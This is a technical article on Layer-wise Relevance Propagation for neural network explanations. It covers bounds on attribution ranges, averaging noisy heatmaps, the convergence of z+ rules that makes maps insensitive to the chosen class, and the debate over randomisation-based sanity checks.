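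Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a method from the same year that holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant. Attribution graphs, which trace paths of influence inside language models, also hold them constant. Holding the weights constant suits a user who wants to know which tokens supplied the information a head passed on. A user who wants to know why the head attended to those tokens needs relevance for the keys and queries, even if the relevance no longer adds up to the correct total.

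The rule can also differ from layer to layer. When *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* switched the rule one layer at a time, holding the weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT, while AttnLRP's treatment of the products sometimes worked better in the early layers.

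## What do the matrices prove about the size of attributions?

Adding a little noise to an image or altering its colours can noticeably change its attribution map. Users therefore often compute maps for several altered copies of an image and average them. SmoothGrad does this with gradients and noisy copies, and SmoothLRP does the same with LRP. Noise and colour changes leave every pixel in its place, so users can average the maps pixel by pixel.

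Each copy requires another backward pass. How many copies are needed depends on how much the attribution of one pixel can vary between them, and Binder and colleagues use the attribution matrices to bound that range. They proved four results in 2025 and renumbered them for the 2026 conference version. The text below uses the 2025 numbers.

| Result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A singular value for every relevance-conserving rule | Theorem 3 | Theorem 6 |
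| An upper limit on the singular values for LRP-β | Theorem 4 | Theorem 7 |
| Limits on the positive and negative attributions for LRP-β | Lemma 7 | Theorem 3 |
| The same limits for LRP-γ | Lemma 8 | Theorem 4 |

### How far one matrix can stretch a vector

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its length. The largest singular value of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length, and the other singular values are the factors for directions at right angles to the one where that happens.

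Under a relevance-conserving rule, every column of the attribution matrix $M$ sums to 1. For a layer with $S$ inputs and $R$ outputs, the transpose $M^\top$ therefore turns a vector of $S$ ones into a vector of $R$ ones. These vectors have lengths $\sqrt S$ and $\sqrt R$, so the stretching factor is $\sqrt{R/S}$. Binder and colleagues write this as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\mathbf 1^\top\,MM^\top\,\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\mathbf 1=\frac RS$$

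and conclude in Theorem 3 that $\sqrt{R/S}$ is a singular value of $M$.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the left side is a Rayleigh quotient, the squared stretching factor in one direction. It can't exceed the square of the largest singular value, but it needn't equal the square of any singular value. The vector of ones is a singular direction only if all rows of $M$ have the same sum, that is, if every input receives the same total share.

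The small network is a counterexample. Its first LRP-0 matrix at the inputs (1, 2) has two rows and two columns, so the theorem predicts a singular value of 1:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&2\\2/3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1M_1^\top=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}37&-16\\-16&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of the second matrix are 5 and 5/9, so the singular values of $M_1$ are √5 ≈ 2.236 and 0.745. The rows of $M_1$ sum to 7/3 and −1/3. The 2026 version repeats the theorem and its proof unchanged.

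The calculation does prove that the largest singular value is at least $\sqrt{R/S}$. That bound is enough for Binder and colleagues, who use the theorem to explain why the number of outputs appears in the next theorem.

Theorem 4 limits the singular values for LRP-β from above:

$$\sqrt R\,\sqrt{(1+\beta)^2+\beta^2}\;\le\;\sqrt R\,(1+\sqrt2\,\beta).$$

The proof sums the squared entries of $M$ because this sum is at least the square of the largest singular value. Each column contains a unit's positive fractions multiplied by $1+\beta$ and its negative fractions multiplied by $-\beta$. The fractions of each sign lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most 1, so their squares also sum to at most 1. Each of the $R$ columns therefore contributes at most $(1+\beta)^2+\beta^2$. For the first layer of the small network with β = 1, the upper bound on the largest singular value is √10 ≈ 3.16, and the true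 value is √5.

The factor $\sqrt R$ can't be removed in general, because if all $R$ units pass their whole relevance to the same input, $M$ has one row of ones and its largest singular value is exactly $\sqrt R$. But the factor makes the limit very large for real networks. The first layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million outputs, so it contributes a factor of 1,792 even under the z+ rule, where the attributions are never negative and sum to 1. The limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for all layers. Binder and colleagues expect this product to be of little use for averages and turn to another method.

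### Counting positive and negative relevance separately

The proof of Lemma 7 tracks two totals from the output to the input. $P_t$ is the sum of the positive attributions after $t$ layers, and $N_t$ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones.

Under LRP-β, a unit with positive relevance $v$ sends down positive messages that sum to at most $(1+\beta)v$ and negative ones that sum to at most $\beta v$. For a unit with negative relevance, the signs are reversed. Adding up all units gives

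$$P_t\le(1+\beta)P_{t-1}+\beta N_{t-1},\qquad N_t\le\beta P_{t-1}+(1+\beta)N_{t-1}.$$

The totals can be smaller than the right-hand sides because messages with opposite signs cancel when they reach the same input. At the output, $P_0=1$ and $N_0=0$, since the starting weights are never negative and sum to 1. From this, Binder and colleagues prove by induction that

$$P_n\le2^{n-1}(1+\beta)^n,\qquad N_n\le2^{n-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{n-1}.$$

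No single attribution can be above the limit for $P_n$ or below minus the limit for $N_n$. The distance between these two values is the range that the averaging results need:

$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}.$$

For the small network with β = 1, the lemma limits attributions to between −4 and 8, and the actual shares are −1.33 and 2.33. This limit doesn't depend on the weights or the width of the layers, so for wide networks it improves on the singular-value limit, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

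### A tighter limit from the column sums

Much of that growth comes from the induction, which at every step replaces a term containing the factor $\beta^2$ with a larger one containing $(1+\beta)^2$. Keeping the original inequalities gives a smaller range. The following derivation does not come from Binder and colleagues.

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$P_t+N_t\le(1+2\beta)(P_{t-1}+N_{t-1}),$$

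so the absolute values of all attributions together sum to at most $(1+2\beta)^n$. The factor $1+2\beta$ is the largest possible column sum of $M$ when every entry is taken as positive. If both inequalities held with equality at every layer, $P_t-N_t$ would stay at 1. The two limits are therefore

$$P_n\le\frac{(1+2\beta)^n+1}{2},\qquad N_n\le\frac{(1+2\beta)^n-1}{2},$$

and the range is $(1+2\beta)^n$. Like Lemma 7, it also holds for units whose contributions all have the same sign.

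| β | Layers | Range from Lemma 7 | Range from column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 512 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 39,366 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 786,432 | 59,049 |

The first row holds because z+ shares can't be negative or exceed 1. For other values of β, no smaller limit on the sum of absolute attributions holds for every network. Suppose each unit has two inputs that feed no other unit, with contributions 2 and −1. With β = 1 the shares are also 2 and −1. Each input receives only one message, so nothing cancels, and the absolute attributions after $n$ layers sum to exactly $3^n$. In ordinary networks each input feeds many units, so many messages cancel and the sum is probably far smaller.

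The same method works for any rule whose absolute column sums have an upper limit. LRP-0 has no such limit. In the small network at (1, 3.98), for example, the shares are 200 and −199, so the absolute column sum is 399.

The limit also depends on the rule used at skip connections. If a program used LRP-0 shares at the additions in ResNet-50, the limit would not hold for the whole network, even if all convolutions used LRP-β. In a transformer, the attention and normalisation layers would also need rules with limited column sums.

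### Why the gradient's limit contains the weights

For the gradient, the corresponding range is

$$2L^{n-1}\,\|W_n\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the activation functions and $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of a weight matrix. In the small network $L$ is 1 and both weight matrices have a largest singular value of √5, so the range is 10. Multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the gradient by 100 and raises the range to 1,000. The LRP-β shares stay the same, because the factor of 10 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every fraction.

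Binder and colleagues compare this with gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients during training. The comparison is loose because clipping only changes gradients above a threshold, while LRP-β normalises every column.

Part of this independence comes from how the backward pass starts. When all weights of the small network grow tenfold, its output rises from 5 to 500. If LRP starts from the class score, as in the older convention, its relevances therefore grow 100-fold, as the gradient does. Dividing gradient×input by the output makes it independent of the overall scale too. In the small network, this gives (0, 1) before and after the change.

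But dividing by the output doesn't limit the cancellation inside the network. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient×input divided by the output is the LRP-0 attribution, and its shares can be arbitrarily large. LRP-β prevents this at each unit by normalising the positive and negative contributions separately, and the gradient has no equivalent step.

The 2025 version also argues that the gradient's limit grows with the width of the layers. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the length of a vector of $R$ weights is about $\sqrt R\,\sigma$. The paper treats σ as fixed, but common initialisation schemes make it smaller in wider layers. For a square layer of width S with σ² = 2/S, a usual choice for ReLU networks, the largest singular value is about 2.8 at any large width, so the gradient's limit still grows with depth but hardly with width.

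### LRP-γ needs a condition

LRP-γ divides positive and negative contributions by the same sum, so its denominator can approach zero. For example, suppose a unit has contributions 0.01 and −1.009, and γ = 100. The rule multiplies the positive contribution by 101, which gives 1.01, so the denominator is 1.01 − 1.009 = 0.001. The shares are 1,010 and −1,009.

Lemma 8 excludes such cases. It requires γ to be greater than 1 and, for every unit with positive contributions,

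$$\sqrt\gamma>\frac{|z^-|}{z^+},$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are again the sums of its positive and negative contributions. In the example the right side is 100.9 and the left side is 10. When the condition holds, the range for $n$ layers is

$$2^{n-1}b^{n-1}\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt\gamma}+\frac1{\sqrt\gamma-1}\right),$$

with $b$ for the larger of the two fractions in the brackets. For ten layers and γ = 100, this is about 1,600.

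Column sums again give a much smaller number, by a calculation that is not in the lemma's proof. Under the condition, the absolute column sum is below

$$\frac{1+\gamma+\sqrt\gamma}{1+\gamma-\sqrt\gamma},$$

which is 111/91 ≈ 1.22 for γ = 100. Ten layers give a range of about 7.3.

The condition depends on the weights, although they don't appear in the formula, because they determine the contributions. In a ReLU network without biases, every active hidden unit has more positive than negative contributions, so the ratio is below 1 and any γ above 1 satisfies the condition. Inactive units can violate the condition harmlessly because they receive no relevance. However, a positive bias can keep a unit active even when its negative contributions are larger. With a GELU or SiLU, units with negative pre-activations, such as the one in the example, can also receive relevance.

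The 2026 version adds a variant called lifted LRP-γ that enforces the condition. For each unit, it replaces γ with $(|z^-|/z^+)^2$ if that number is larger. In the example, this raises γ from 100 to about 10,181, and the shares become 1.01 and −0.01. Units that already meet the condition keep the γ that the user chose.

### How many copies are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality turns these ranges into sample sizes. Let $A_i$ be the attribution of one input on copy $i$, $\bar A$ its average over $m$ independently altered copies, and $E[A]$ the value that the average approaches as $m$ grows. If every $A_i$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then for any tolerance $\theta$

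$$\Pr\big(|\bar A-E[A]|\ge\theta\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\theta^2}{(u-l)^2}\right).$$

The required number of copies is proportional to the square of the range. With the z+ rule and the range of 1 from the column sums, a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 copies. Lemma 7's range of 512 for ten layers raises this to 48 million. With β = 1, even the tighter range gives about 640 billion copies, so the inequality offers no practical guarantee for that rule.

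The 185 copies guarantee the tolerance for only one input at a time, and covering all inputs of an image together takes 781 copies. More importantly, a tolerance of 0.1 is far too coarse. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so the average share is about 7 in a million. At most ten inputs can have an expected share of 0.1 or more, so a map of all zeros would meet the tolerance for all the others.

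The inequality requires about 4·10¹⁰ copies to reduce the error to the size of an average share. It uses only the range and doesn't account for most shares being tiny. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is very small for a number between 0 and 1 with a very small mean. For an input with an average share, this reduces the requirement to about 1.5 million copies, still far more than the tens of copies that people use for SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP.

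These are worst-case figures, and real maps may settle much sooner. It therefore takes measurement to find out whether LRP maps settle sooner than gradient maps.

### The measurements

Binder and colleagues compared the methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and one transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each of the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, they drew two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies. One type of alteration added normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The other changed brightness by up to 12.5%, contrast by up to 50% and saturation by up to 20%, and shifted the hue slightly.

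The value that an average approaches is unknown, so they measured the distance between the averages of the two sets:

$$s_1=\big\|\bar A^{(1)}-\bar A^{(2)}\big\|_2 .$$

For independent sets, the expected square of this distance is twice the expected squared error of one average, so the distance is a reasonable substitute for the error. A second measure, $s_2$, first rescales both averages to length 1. For each measure, the ratio is the gradient's median over the 1,000 images divided by LRP's median. A ratio above 1 means that the LRP averages were closer together.

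In the 2025 version, ResNet-50 had the following ratios for the gradient against LRP-β with β = 0. The last column is the first ratio divided by the second.

| Alteration | Copies | Without rescaling | With rescaling | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25 | 447 | 2.2 | 203 |
| Noise | 50 | 546 | 2.6 | 210 |
| Noise | 100 | 655 | 3.1 | 211 |
| Colour | 25 | 1,247 | 2.1 | 594 |
| Colour | 50 | 1,509 | 2.6 | 580 |
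| Colour | 100 | 1,796 | 3.0 | 599 |

Most of the difference in the third column is a difference of scale. Dividing every gradient map by 1,000 would divide the ratios there by 1,000 without changing how the heatmaps look. The quotient estimates how much larger the gradient maps are than the LRP maps. It stays near 200 for noise and near 600 for colour changes regardless of the number of copies, as expected for a difference in scale. After accounting for scale, a factor of 2 to 3 remains.

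The LRP maps are small because their shares sum to 1 over 150,528 inputs. A perfectly even map would have a length of 0.0026. The gradient has no such constraint. The experiment also squares the derivatives, which is a common way to display them but exaggerates differences in scale. The limit for the gradient applies to the derivatives before squaring. On Swin, the ratio without rescaling reached 78,109, while the highest with rescaling was 5.1.

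The p-values don't help to separate scale from stability. They come from a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and many of the comparisons without rescaling have a p-value of 1.67·10⁻¹⁶⁵, the smallest the test can return for 1,000 pairs under the usual normal approximation. This means the gradient's distance was larger for every image, which a large enough difference in scale guarantees.

A factor of 2 or 3 would still matter in practice. If both errors shrink with the square root of the number of copies, halving the error takes four times as many copies. A ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 would then let LRP match the gradient's error with roughly a quarter to a tenth of the copies.

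### Results after rescaling

The advantage after rescaling depends on the rule and the network, and it changed between the two versions of the paper. The table compares each rule with the gradient and gives the lowest and highest ratios over both alterations and all sample sizes.

| Rule | Version | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2-S | Swin-V2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-β, β = 0 | 2025 | 2.1–3.1 | 2.8–4.9 | 3.3–5.1 |
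| LRP-β, β = 0 | 2026 | 1.1–2.1 | 1.8–3.1 | 1.7–4.2 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 2025 | 0.9–1.3 | 1.1–1.9 | 1.5–2.2 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 2026 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.7–2.5 | 0.7–1.8 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | 2025 | 2.1–2.9 | 2.8–4.9 | 0.3–0.4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | 2026 | 0.2–1.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Lifted LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | 2026 | 1.1–2.0 | 0.9–1.7 | 2.1–3.9 |

Only β = 0 does better than the gradient in every case in both versions. With β = 1, the 2026 ratios are below 1 for noise on all three networks and above 1 for colour changes. The limits imply that β = 0 does better than β = 1, and the results agree throughout. The limits don't determine how either setting compares with the gradient after rescaling, because dividing by a map's length can magnify small differences.

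Gradient×input is a closer comparison for LRP-β than the squared gradient, since it also divides the output among the inputs. LRP-β does better against it, with ratios of 5.1 to 8.2 for β = 0 and 2.4 to 4.2 for β = 1 in the 2026 results for ResNet-50 with rescaling.

LRP-γ changed the most between versions. On EfficientNet without rescaling, the 2025 ratios against the gradient were between 1,490 and 7,093 for γ = 100 and γ = 1,000. In the 2026 version they are between 0.1 and 4.7, so the gradient averages were often closer together even though gradient maps tend to be much larger. The lifted variant raises the ratios again, to between 470 and 9,145.

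Lifting changes γ only for units that break the condition of Lemma 8, so those units very likely made the plain rule unstable. EfficientNet uses SiLU and Swin uses GELU, so both can pass relevance to units with negative pre-activations. The 2025 version had not checked whether the condition held in its experiments.

Stable averages are not evidence that an explanation is right. A method that returned the same map for every image would give a stable average from a single copy, and the limit for LRP-β is the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Binder and colleagues therefore also tested faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet images by removing the most relevant regions first. Faithfulness deteriorated when β was too high or γ too low, and these settings also widen the range of possible attributions.

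They also compared the plain and lifted versions of LRP-γ on a second faithfulness measure, which samples image regions uniformly. Higher scores are better.

| Network | γ = 100 | γ = 5 | Lifted, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 0.03 | below 0 | 0.04 |

The lifted rule scored highest on both networks, with p-values below 0.00003. But all the scores are close to zero, so the differences are reliable but small. Binder and colleagues point out that uniform sampling gives much weight to regions with low attribution, while the evidence in ImageNet photographs usually occupies a small area. The first test is probably the better guide for choosing γ.

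## Do the later layers still influence the explanation?

A classifier's last layers choose between the classes, so the explanation for one class should depend on them, but under the z+ rule it sometimes doesn't. In the earlier small network with the second output $f_2=h_1-2h_2$, only the first hidden unit contributes positively to either output at the inputs (1, 2). The z+ rule sends all relevance through that unit, so both outputs get the same shares, (1/3, 2/3). LRP-0 gives them different shares, (0, 1) and (−3, 4).

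With only two hidden units, this could be a coincidence. Sixt and colleagues argue that deep networks behave this way in general. The z+ matrices have no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector, so the choice of class can change only the scale of the map.

### Why the columns become alike

Suppose that every layer of a network had the attribution matrix

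$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Relevance that starts at either of the two units is divided in the proportions given by that unit's column. The table shows the two columns of the product after several layers. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Layers | Start at unit 1 | Start at unit 2 | Difference | Cosine similarity |
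|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.3 | 0.838 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.09 | 0.984 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | 0.9986 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 | 0.99999 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, because only 0.3 of the relevance depends on which unit it comes from. At least 0.4 always goes to the first input and at least 0.3 to the second.

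Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues extends this to matrices that differ from layer to layer. The matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ have no negative entries, their sizes stay bounded, and they approach a limit as the sequence continues. In that limit, no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The product then converges to a rank-1 matrix:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=c\,\gamma^\top .$$

Two columns without negative entries are orthogonal only if no row is nonzero in both, which means the two units share no inputs.

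The proof can be pictured geometrically. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of the columns of $A_1$ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone that those columns span. The columns of $A_1A_2A_3$ lie inside the cone spanned by the columns of $A_1A_2$, and so on. The conditions are meant to ensure that the cone keeps shrinking until only one direction is left. Since $A_1$ is the matrix nearest the input, the early layers determine the first cone, and the later layers can only affect which direction within it remains.

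As stated, the theorem is too broad. The matrix

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

meets all the conditions if every $A_i$ equals $B$, but its powers approach a matrix whose first two columns are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). These point in different directions, so the limit has rank 2. The proof goes wrong where it rescales all columns to length 1 because angles don't depend on length. The next matrix adds the columns together, and their lengths do affect the direction of that sum. In this example the third column halves at every step, until it no longer pulls the other two together.

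Conservation fixes the theorem for the z+ rule, because a column that sums to 1 cannot shrink to zero. A standard result on Markov chains then gives the rate at which differences shrink. If every pair of columns has at least a fraction $o$ of its shares in common, one layer multiplies the difference between two distributions of relevance by at most $1-o$. For $A$, the common part is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which gives the factor of 0.3.

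Conservation also determines what the limit looks like. If $c$ is scaled to sum to 1, the columns of $c\gamma^\top$ sum to 1 only if every entry of $\gamma$ is 1. For any starting vector $q$ whose weights sum to 1, we get

$$c\,\gamma^\top q=c .$$

Every class therefore has the same map. If the backward pass starts from the class score $f_k$ instead, the map is $f_k\,c$, and a negative score reverses the map's sign. The vector $c$ still depends on the image and on the layers near the input.

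Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the channel numbers of VGG-16. When the matrices had no negative entries, the columns approached each other exponentially fast and were identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the convergence only slightly.

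### Convolutions converge more slowly

In a convolutional layer, units far apart have no inputs in common, so their columns are orthogonal and the theorem doesn't apply directly. The extreme case is a 1×1 convolution, where each unit receives input from a single position. A chain of such layers can mix the channels at each position but can't move relevance between positions. The matrices therefore converge separately at each position, and the later layers still determine how much relevance each position gets.

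With larger filters, the units' inputs overlap more with every layer. Two units at opposite corners of a 7×7 grid are six steps apart. Each 3×3 convolution extends each unit's reach by one step, so the two share inputs after three convolutions. The last group of convolutions in ResNet-50 works on a 7×7 grid, where Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers at the top mix all positions at once.

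### How LRP-0 and DeepLIFT escape

Negative shares can make columns differ more. For two units with two inputs each, let the columns be $(a,\,1-a)$ and $(b,\,1-b)$. The layer multiplies differences between classes by $a-b$, which can't exceed 1 in absolute value if all shares lie between 0 and 1. In the first layer of the small network, this factor is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 under the z+ rule. Under LRP-0 it is 1/3 − 2 = −5/3, so the differences grow.

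LRP-0 equals gradient×input in a ReLU network, and Sixt and colleagues class it with the gradient methods, which did not converge in their measurements. Sixt and colleagues don't prove that a chain of Jacobians can never approach rank 1.

The tested version of DeepLIFT passes positive and negative relevance down separately, but lets each affect the other. Positive relevance in a lower layer comes from positive relevance through positive weights and from negative relevance through negative weights. When this crossing was removed, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones, DeepLIFT converged too.

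Chains can converge even when some shares are negative. In a simulation with random matrices, Sixt and colleagues added the negative entries back with a weight, and the chains still converged when that weight was below 4. They therefore tested LRP-α5β4 as well as the more common LRP-α2β1.

### Three tests of the later layers

Sixt and colleagues ran their tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 validation images for each. Two of the tests use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare heatmaps.

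The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one VGG-16 example, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same, although the two classes should depend on different evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the parameter-randomisation test in 2018 as a sanity check. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and measures how much the heatmap changes. Randomising the last layer of VGG-16 sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ map, as expected if only the scale $f_k$ had changed. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the similarity both with and without inverting the map, and kept the higher value. The methods split into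 the same two groups as before, and in one group the maps stayed nearly the same even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

The third test leaves the network alone and randomises the relevance. It puts two random vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ in place of the relevance at a late layer, passes both down, and computes their cosine similarity in each layer below:

$$\frac{r_1^\top r_2}{\|r_1\|\,\|r_2\|},$$

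where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the vectors that arrive. If the matrices in between have rank 1, both results lie along the same line. Each image had five random vectors, so there were 1,000 paths in total.

All methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. However, LRP-α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, and its maps were noisy. A similarity of 0.99 still corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Under the z+ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the small CIFAR-10 network, which corresponds to an angle of less than 0.1 degrees.

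In convolutional layers, this test compares the channels at one position at a time. A value near 1 means that the mixture of channels at that position is fixed, but the amount of relevance there could still vary between classes. The random-logit test can detect this variation because it compares whole heatmaps.

PatternAttribution, deconvolution, RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation also failed. The theorem explains the failure of only the z+ rule and equivalent methods. Deconvolution, RectGrad and Guided Backpropagation apply extra nonlinear steps to the backward signal, so their failure needs a different explanation.

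Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why more people hadn't noticed the problem. There is usually no correct heatmap to compare with, so it is easy to blame a strange one on the network. Most images in the standard datasets also show only one kind of object. The insensitivity may be harmless in some applications. For example, local features in a brain scan may be enough to show signs of Alzheimer's disease if the image contains no evidence for a competing diagnosis.

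### Composite and contrastive rules

Others had noticed that heatmaps for different classes looked alike and proposed remedies. One remedy uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested this combination with α = 1 and α = 2.

On VGG-16, randomising the weights mostly changed the brightness of whole regions in the composite maps, while the fine structure stayed the same. This is because the relevance vectors, as measured by cosine similarity, stayed distinct through the fully connected layers but began to converge as soon as the composite switched to LRP-αβ. A user can therefore learn which region supports a class, but the details highlighted inside that region come from the early layers.

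ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so LRP-0 has less effect there. Average pooling then spreads the LRP-0 result over the whole 7×7 grid, and the convolutions below mix the positions again. Sixt and colleagues conclude that composite rules don't solve the problem for this network.

Contrastive LRP computes one z+ map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together. It scales each to sum to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive part. If the matrices had fully converged, the subtraction would give zero. In practice, a small difference remains. For the matrix $A$, it is (0.0024, −0.0024) after five layers. Rescaling it for display would make it look as strong as any other heatmap.

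Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation instead changes the last fully connected layer. It subtracts a second matrix, computed in the same way from the negated weights, which introduces negative shares. This also makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but every layer below still uses the z+ rule. According to Sixt and colleagues, adding more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. They conclude that the underlying convergence remains in both contrastive methods. They suggest propagating negative relevance through the whole network, as DeepLIFT does.

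### What does the randomisation test reward?

Several of the researchers who developed LRP replied that randomisation is a poor way to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared randomisation with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants had done worse under randomisation than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, but clearly beat them in the occlusion test.

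Part of the reason, they argue, is that SSIM rewards noise. For two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also close to zero. A method that returned random numbers would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

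Their second argument is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, Binder, Weber and colleagues kept the layers up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five seeds. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball still stood out in the LRP maps, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant.

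Skip connections further reduce the effect of randomising a layer. When one convolution near the top of ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that convolution. The part of the LRP map that came through the convolution changed a lot, while the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network, which still behaved much as before.

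Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but the activations in one are at least ten times as large as those in the other. With random normal weights, the probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a unit is at most about 3%, by their Theorem 2. The limit rises to 25% if the weaker group has 100 times as many members.

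These arguments weaken the parameter-randomisation test, but only partly affect the other evidence from Sixt and colleagues. The cosine-similarity test uses neither SSIM nor random weights. The random-logit test does use SSIM, so noise may lower the scores of gradient methods, but noise can't explain why the z+ maps for two classes are almost identical. Some similarity is reasonable because all classes share the lower layers, but the maps shouldn't be almost identical when the evidence for the classes differs. LRP-0 gives different maps for different classes in the same network.

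The occlusion results also leave open whether the later layers influence the explanation. If an image contains one object, a map that highlights it for every class will still find the pixels that matter for the top class. Guided Backpropagation did well under occlusion, even though its maps stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16. A more informative test would use images with two objects, explain each class in turn, and check whether occluding the highlighted pixels lowers that class's score more than the other's.

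Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights. They see randomisation as a valid check of whether the explanation changes at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. The abstract of the version published in 2023 is milder and warns that researchers can overinterpret the test if they make it their primary criterion. The 2022 paper suggests excluding the parts of the explanation that ought to stay the same, such as the contribution of a skip connection, but this would need a different procedure for each architecture.

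### Two revised tests

In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two ways to repair the randomisation test. They reported experiments with both in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

The first, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise before comparing heatmaps by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image, for both the original and the randomised network. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that no features from trained lower layers remain. On ImageNet, averaging made the gradient methods look worse but barely changed the scores of the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation.

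This supports the claim that noise had favoured gradients, but the effect was modest. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using up to 300 copies made little further difference, so most of the gap must have another cause.

Bottom-up randomisation is less useful for testing whether later layers influence the explanation. It changes the early layers first, and a fully converged z+ map depends on those layers, so the map could change immediately even if it contained no information about the class.

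The second test, Efficient MPRT, avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into the bins of a histogram and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{randomised})-\xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}.$$

A positive score means the explanation has become more complex, which Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method when its network is randomised. They tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on the smaller LeNet with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. No method was best in every test, and no method's explanations reached the entropy of a random map, even after full randomisation.

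This avoids the problems with SSIM but discards pixel positions. If all the relevance moved from a cat to a dog and kept the same values, the histogram would not change. The test also randomises all the layers together, so we can't use it to identify which ones influenced the map.

### Direction and size

Binder and colleagues offer another explanation for LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation in their 2025 paper on averages. Their bounds on LRP-β attributions don't depend on the weights, so replacing the weights can't push the attributions outside those bounds.

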